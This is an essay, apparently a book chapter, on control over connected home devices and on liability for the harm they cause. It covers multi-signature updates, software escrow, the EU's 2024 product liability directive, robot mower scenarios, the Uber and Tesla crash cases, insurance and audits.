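Suppose police officers ask a lock's manufacturer to open a front door remotely. If they believe that someone inside is dying, they should get in, because danger to life comes first. In England and Wales, police may enter a home without a warrant to save life or limb. The lock doesn't change that, because officers can still break down the door. A remote command might save a minute or two and avoid the cost of a new door.

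The manufacturer can't see who is calling, though. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. If a burglar could open a door the same way, the remote command would endanger more people than it saved. Residents who want emergency workers to be able to get in quickly can arrange it themselves. Many older people keep a spare key in a small box by the door and give the code to carers or an ambulance service. A smart lock could have an emergency code that the resident chooses and can cancel.

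Police who want to unlock a home remotely to search for evidence need a warrant or similar legal power, as for other government commands to devices. Nobody's life is in immediate danger in such a case, and the request doesn't become a collective limit just because it comes from a public authority. Notifying the owner is especially important here, because a resident might otherwise never know that anyone had been inside. The lock could provide this notice by recording the entry where the resident can see it.

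The order of precedence helps much less with locks than with electricity. People who agree that saving a life comes first can still disagree about whether the caller is a police officer, or whether anyone is in danger. In a power shortage, the operator can measure the overload and limit every device by a similar amount. A lock is either open or closed, so it has no middle setting that protects the resident while the parties check the facts.

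### Dividing control between several parties

An order of precedence is useful only if whoever controls the software can't quietly change it. Several proposals would reduce this risk by dividing the power to change or disable devices.

The first is to require two parties to approve a risky update. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Justin Samuel and colleagues, 2010) proposed a design in which a computer accepts an update only if enough separate digital keys have signed it, such as two out of three. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two of the three is about 0.03%. Large software projects have adopted the design, and a later version called Uptane applies it to cars.

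If only the manufacturer holds the keys, they protect owners from thieves but not from the manufacturer. Protecting owners from both would require an outsider, such as a testing laboratory, to hold one key, which household device makers don't generally arrange. The outsider would need staff who understand the software, and waiting for them could delay an urgent fix. It would make sense to require the outsider's signature only for updates that remove functions or give someone new powers over the device. Under that rule, Yarbo could still have closed its remote connections within days, but a company couldn't disable a working hub without outside approval.

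A second approval doesn't ensure that an update is safe. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed the company's automated checks and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Manufacturers can catch such mistakes more cheaply, and without outside help, by sending each update to a few devices first.

Software escrow, which Schneier wanted for connected devices, can protect customers if a manufacturer fails. A third party holds the code and releases it under agreed conditions. Businesses have bought this protection for important software for decades, but it is rare in consumer products. The deposit costs money every year, and someone has to update it with each new version and check that it works. Owners would also need the server software, and perhaps the keys that let a device accept new code. Releasing those keys would be dangerous, because anyone who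 had them could send malicious software to every device.

An escrow agreement should release the code when a company ends support, as well as when it becomes insolvent. Belkin didn't go bankrupt when it shut down the Wemo service, so an agreement that covered only insolvency would not have helped its customers.

Published code can bring a product back, as it did for the smartwatch company Pebble, which had no escrow agreement. Pebble closed in 2016, and Google, which had come to own its software, published most of the code in January 2025. Pebble's founder then sold new watches that ran it. By then, eight years had passed, and many owners had presumably thrown their old watches away. Escrow could make such a release much faster, but someone would still have to be willing to maintain the code.

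Local operation is the best tested of these ideas. The UK's regulations require a car charger to remain able to charge when it loses its network connection, so a failed server can't leave the owner with an uncharged car. The main drawback is that owners can escape demand response by disconnecting the charger. German owners, by contrast, have to keep their devices controllable at all times. One way to reconcile these requirements is for a disconnected device to keep its default hours and random delay, which need no network. In the 22-home pilot, the operator sent its commands through the power lines, so they didn't depend on anyone's Wi-Fi.

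The last proposal is to keep logs that no single party controls. Germany already does this in part. Network operators have to record each limit, the measurements behind it, and its strength and duration. Owners must be able to show that their devices followed the limit. Both keep their records for at least two years, so an investigator could compare them. Since 1 March 2025, operators that have limited devices also have to publish their actions on a shared website, according to the energy industry association BDEW. The website gives monthly figures by postcode, including the number of devices, the average cut and the total time.

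These logs aren't fully independent because each operator writes its own, and monthly figures can obscure an evening with unusually many limits. But residents can see whether the operator limits their area much more often than others, and the operator has to publish what it is doing to reduce those limits. Colorado's customers had only a message on a locked thermostat. A record they could check afterwards would have let them judge whether the emergency justified the lockout.

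## Who answers when a connected device does harm

A log can show who gave an order, but someone still has to pay when a device injures a person. A common principle is that whoever had the power to prevent the harm should answer for it. This seems fair, and it gives people with that power a reason to use it carefully.

The principle is easy to apply when someone drops a hammer. It is harder to apply when a robot mower runs over a child's foot. Suppose the mower had learned its routes over a summer in one garden, used another company's AI model to recognise obstacles, and received new software the night before the accident. The owner chose the mowing times, the manufacturer wrote the update, and the other company trained the model, but none of them decided that the mower should keep going with a foot in front of it.

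It makes sense to hold responsible whoever could have changed the conditions that led to the mower's movement, since nobody controlled the movement itself. The manufacturer picked the model, decided what the mower could learn and could have tested the update for longer. The model's supplier had some of the same power. The owner could have kept children off the lawn, but he had no practical way to examine the software. By this principle, the manufacturer is mainly responsible, though several parties can be responsible at once. Sharing responsibility is no problem for the child's family as long as they don't have to work out each party's share before anyone pays.

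It is more likely to go wrong when a person has control mostly in name.

### Blaming the nearest person

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators made mistakes after an indicator light misled them about a valve.

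On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. They had also made it wait a second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

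Vasquez had a working brake pedal but was looking at her phone. The board thought she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

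This is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez neglected a task that she could have performed. But she had the least power over the design and was the only person convicted. The people who delayed the braking and removed the second operator had more control over whether one person's inattention would kill someone, and no criminal court examined their decisions. Uber did face some consequences, since it stopped testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

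Criminal liability usually requires that a person did something wrong, but product liability law can make a company pay for harm caused by a dangerous product without proof that anyone was careless.

### What counts as a manufacturer's control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product, even if it runs on a distant server.

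The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products first sold on that day covered by neither law, because the old rules only cover products sold before then. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this in May 2026. Devices already in people's homes stay under the old rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both sets of rules will operate for about ten years.

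The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines "manufacturer's control" broadly in Article 4(5). A manufacturer controls any component or modification that it supplies, authorises or consents to. It also keeps control of the product for as long as it can supply software updates, even if it never sends one. The directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, add that a manufacturer doesn't consent to an accessory merely because the accessory can connect to its product. A lock maker that supports Matter is therefore not automatically responsible for every hub its customers use.

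According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government justified extending liability beyond the sale by arguing that manufacturers that can still change a product through updates or connected services can also still prevent defects. This reasoning is close to the principle that responsibility follows control.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service, a substantial modification or the lack of a safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after the sale. According to the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should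 remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The mower's manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the mower learned the harmful behaviour in the garden.

### What an injured person has to prove

The child's family still has to prove that the mower was defective, that the child suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Most of the evidence about the software is on the manufacturer's computers. Under Article 9, a court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the family has made a plausible case, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then requires courts to presume some facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

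- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- The product was defective, or the defect caused the damage, if proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the fact in question is likely.

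The presumption about excessive difficulty matters most for AI. The European Union specifies that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics, or how those characteristics make proof difficult. Businesses object that the wording is vague, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance. The objection is reasonable, since judges may well disagree about when difficulty becomes excessive. But the family may have only a damaged mower and a medical report, while the manufacturer has the test results and can use them to disprove the presumption.

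The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to have in force by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. If a country is late, an injured person there can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

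National differences could change the result of a case. Faegre Drinker notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty might be enough. Freeman and colleagues found that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from information it already has, while Finland's would not require this. A Danish family could therefore ask for a list of every similar accident, even if the manufacturer had never compiled one.

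German legislators argued at length about disclosure. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a hearing at which the chamber of commerce DIHK warned that weak protection for trade secrets could make products more expensive. The consumer federation vzbv wanted people to have a right to evidence before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this, because the prospect of a court order would already encourage companies to hand over evidence.

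The final German law goes further than the government's draft. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers and market surveillance authorities. The child's family could therefore obtain documents from the company that trained the model without suing it. A new procedure lets an expert examine source code or training data before the other side sees it, which partly addresses DIHK's concern.

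### One mower, three accidents

Suppose that the manufacturer sold the mower in the EU in 2027, and that the injured child was visiting from next door.

If last night's update made the mower worse at recognising children, the manufacturer is liable because the defect came from its own software. If the fault lay in the other company's model, the family can claim the full amount from either company under European Union rules. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the fault, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, rather than just what its own engineers knew. A trial with a child-sized dummy would probably have revealed this fault. Germany and most other countries that have published laws or bills keep this defence, while Finland's draft omits it.

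The manufacturer's liability is reduced only if the injured person, or somebody for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for her parents or for the mower's owner, so on this wording the manufacturer can't reduce her compensation by arguing that they should have been watching. Nor can it do so by blaming a stranger who exploits a security flaw, as Makris could have done with Yarbo's robots.

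Now suppose that engineers discovered in April that the camera missed small children once its lens had aged, and wrote a correction but never sent it. The manufacturer is liable again, because it could have sent the update. The directive makes the manufacturer pay if the lack of a safety update causes harm, although it doesn't require anyone to supply updates.

The result may change if the manufacturer sent the correction and the owner ignored it. The European Union says manufacturers should not be liable for a missing update if they could not control whether it was installed. The child could then lose her claim because of someone else's neglect, which seems harsh. But if the camera already missed small children when the mower was sold, the mower was defective from the start and the manufacturer would remain liable. That liability gives manufacturers a good reason to install safety updates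 automatically unless the owner objects.

Finally, suppose the owner had installed free software to make the mower work faster, and the new software ignored the sensor that stops the blades. The manufacturer neither made nor authorised this change, so it can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It would still be liable for an original fault in a part the owner hadn't modified.

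Under European Union law, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability if they then make it available on the market or put it into service. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Disabling the blade sensor to mow faster probably qualifies. But making a product available and putting it into service both count only when done "in the course of a commercial activity", so an owner who mows only their own lawn does not take on this liability.

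The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who produces a product for their own use, and software is a product. This probably wouldn't help the family either, because Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer who neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. One recital treats a product as made available or put into service when a software update substantially modifies it, but a recital can't remove the commercial condition from the articles.

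A private tinkerer therefore escapes liability under the directive, while a gardening company that installed the same software on its mowers probably would not. Programmers who give away free and open-source software outside a commercial activity, as Kociemba may do with his thermostat software, are also exempt. The child would have a claim against the owner under ordinary national law, but would usually have to prove that he was careless. That is fairly easy because he disabled a blade sensor, but he may not have the money to pay.

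### Why a manufacturer might give up control

Because the ability to send updates counts as control, a manufacturer could limit its liability by giving up that ability. It might sell a mower that can't receive updates, or shut down its update server after two years. It would then no longer be responsible for defects that arose later, and the mowers would become more dangerous without updates.

The main safeguard is the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require security updates throughout a support period. Prighter's *Recital 31*, a copy of part of that act, explains that the duty to supply updates belongs in the act, while the directive deals with compensation. If a company breaks this duty, its product may be presumed defective, provided the duty was meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

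A manufacturer that cannot update its devices also loses its cheapest way to repair faults present at sale, for which it normally remains liable for ten years. Suppose it has sold 50,000 mowers and a software fault injures one child. It would have to recall the rest or risk more claims, when an update could have repaired them within days. A design that makes a product unsafe early may itself be a defect, since European Union law considers a product's expected lifespan when determining how much safety the public can expect.

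These safeguards weaken after the support period. A responsible company might keep an emergency update channel open for old mowers, but it would then remain liable. A rival that destroyed the digital keys needed to sign updates would be liable for less. To avoid rewarding the rival, the law should keep a manufacturer liable for dangerous flaws that it knew about, or should have found, when it cut the connection.

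The directive might also encourage bricking, because a mower that no longer starts can't injure anyone. The directive doesn't count the loss of the defective product itself or purely financial loss as damage, so a manufacturer worried about injury claims could disable its old mowers without paying their owners anything under these rules. Contract and consumer law have to make bricking expensive enough to prevent this.

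### How American law divides the blame

American product liability is mostly state law, so the comparison can only be rough:

| | EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold on its own | A product | Courts have not settled whether it is one |
| A missing safety update | The manufacturer is liable while it can supply updates | Many states require warnings after sale in some circumstances, but seldom repairs |
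| Someone else was partly to blame | The victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer | In many states the manufacturer pays only its share |
| Punitive damages | Not provided for | Possible for serious misconduct |

An important recent case on driver assistance concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had overridden the car's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. McGee accepted that he had been careless, but testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

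In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. Two California juries had found for Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023, so the Florida verdict doesn't establish a general rule. But it shows that the company that designed a driving system can still be held liable when the driver makes a serious mistake.

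Under the EU directive, if a court found the car defective, Benavides's family and Angulo could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla and left the company to recover McGee's share from him. But European courts usually award far less, and the directive has no equivalent to the $200 million in punitive damages. Europe's approach is better for victims who need one solvent defendant, while the American approach makes each party's share of the blame explicit and can punish a company more heavily.

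The United Kingdom may move closer to the EU by treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed this change on 8 October 2026. The Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish a final report late that year.

### Insurance, recorders and audits

A right to compensation is worth little if the manufacturer has closed, as Neato did, or has no assets in the victim's country. With compulsory insurance, an insurer would be able to pay instead. The German parliament has asked the government to consider requiring it for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, who can be liable in the manufacturer's place. A&O Shearman notes that the parliament made this request in a non-binding resolution, which also covers a privately funded compensation scheme. Such a scheme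 would help when no insurer can be found, but careful manufacturers would have to pay for harm caused by careless ones.

Insurance seems affordable for a machine with blades, such as a robot mower, though cost is the usual objection to it. Suppose that one mower in 100,000 seriously injures someone each year, and that the average claim is €500,000. The expected cost is €5 per mower per year, plus the insurer's expenses. For a light bulb, which is very unlikely to injure anyone, administering a policy might cost more than the claims. A faulty update would be harder to insure against, because it could injure many people in one night, and insurers depend on accidents being mostly unrelated. They would probably limit their total payments, so the state or a common fund might have to cover the rest.

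Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a good model for cars. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the owner altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update he should have known was critical to safety, the insurer still has to pay other victims but can recover the money from him. Under such a rule, the child would be paid even if a private tinkerer was at fault. The arrangement has had little use so far because Britain's full system for self-driving cars isn't yet in place. Compulsory insurance makes sense for machines that can seriously injure bystanders, whether the manufacturer or the owner buys it.

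Event recorders would help courts establish what happened. The three mower accidents differ mainly in which software was running, which updates the manufacturer had offered and who had installed them. A mower could store those facts and a few seconds of sensor readings without keeping video of the garden. The EU already requires event data recorders in new cars, and Germany requires cars with highly automated driving to record when control passes between the driver and the system.

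The period that a device's records cover can affect who is blamed. In 2022, American regulators examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles and similar obstacles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before the impact. A record of only that last moment would have made it look as if the human was driving, helping to create a moral crumple zone.

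An injured person should also be able to have an independent expert read the recorder without the manufacturer's help. In the Florida case, Tesla had said it could not find important crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. The main argument against recorders is privacy, since a log of who was at home could help an abuser or a burglar. A short recording that the device overwrites unless an accident occurs would avoid most of this risk. Under the EU's directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging that safety law requires, which gives manufacturers a reason to comply.

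Independent audits could find dangers before anyone gets hurt. A single report from an outsider made Yarbo repair a flaw that its own engineers had left alone. But the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a customer. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for years while PIP filled implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Audits also go out of date quickly when a device can change overnight.

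Audits are most useful if the auditor can inspect without warning, publishes a summary and checks any update that changes a safety function before most customers receive it. Emergency repairs would need an exception, with the auditor checking them afterwards. Such audits would be expensive for a small manufacturer, so they are easier to justify for robotaxis than for thermostats. Passing an audit shouldn't protect the company from a claim. Under the European Union's directive, complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a mower that passed its audit and then injured a child could still be defective.
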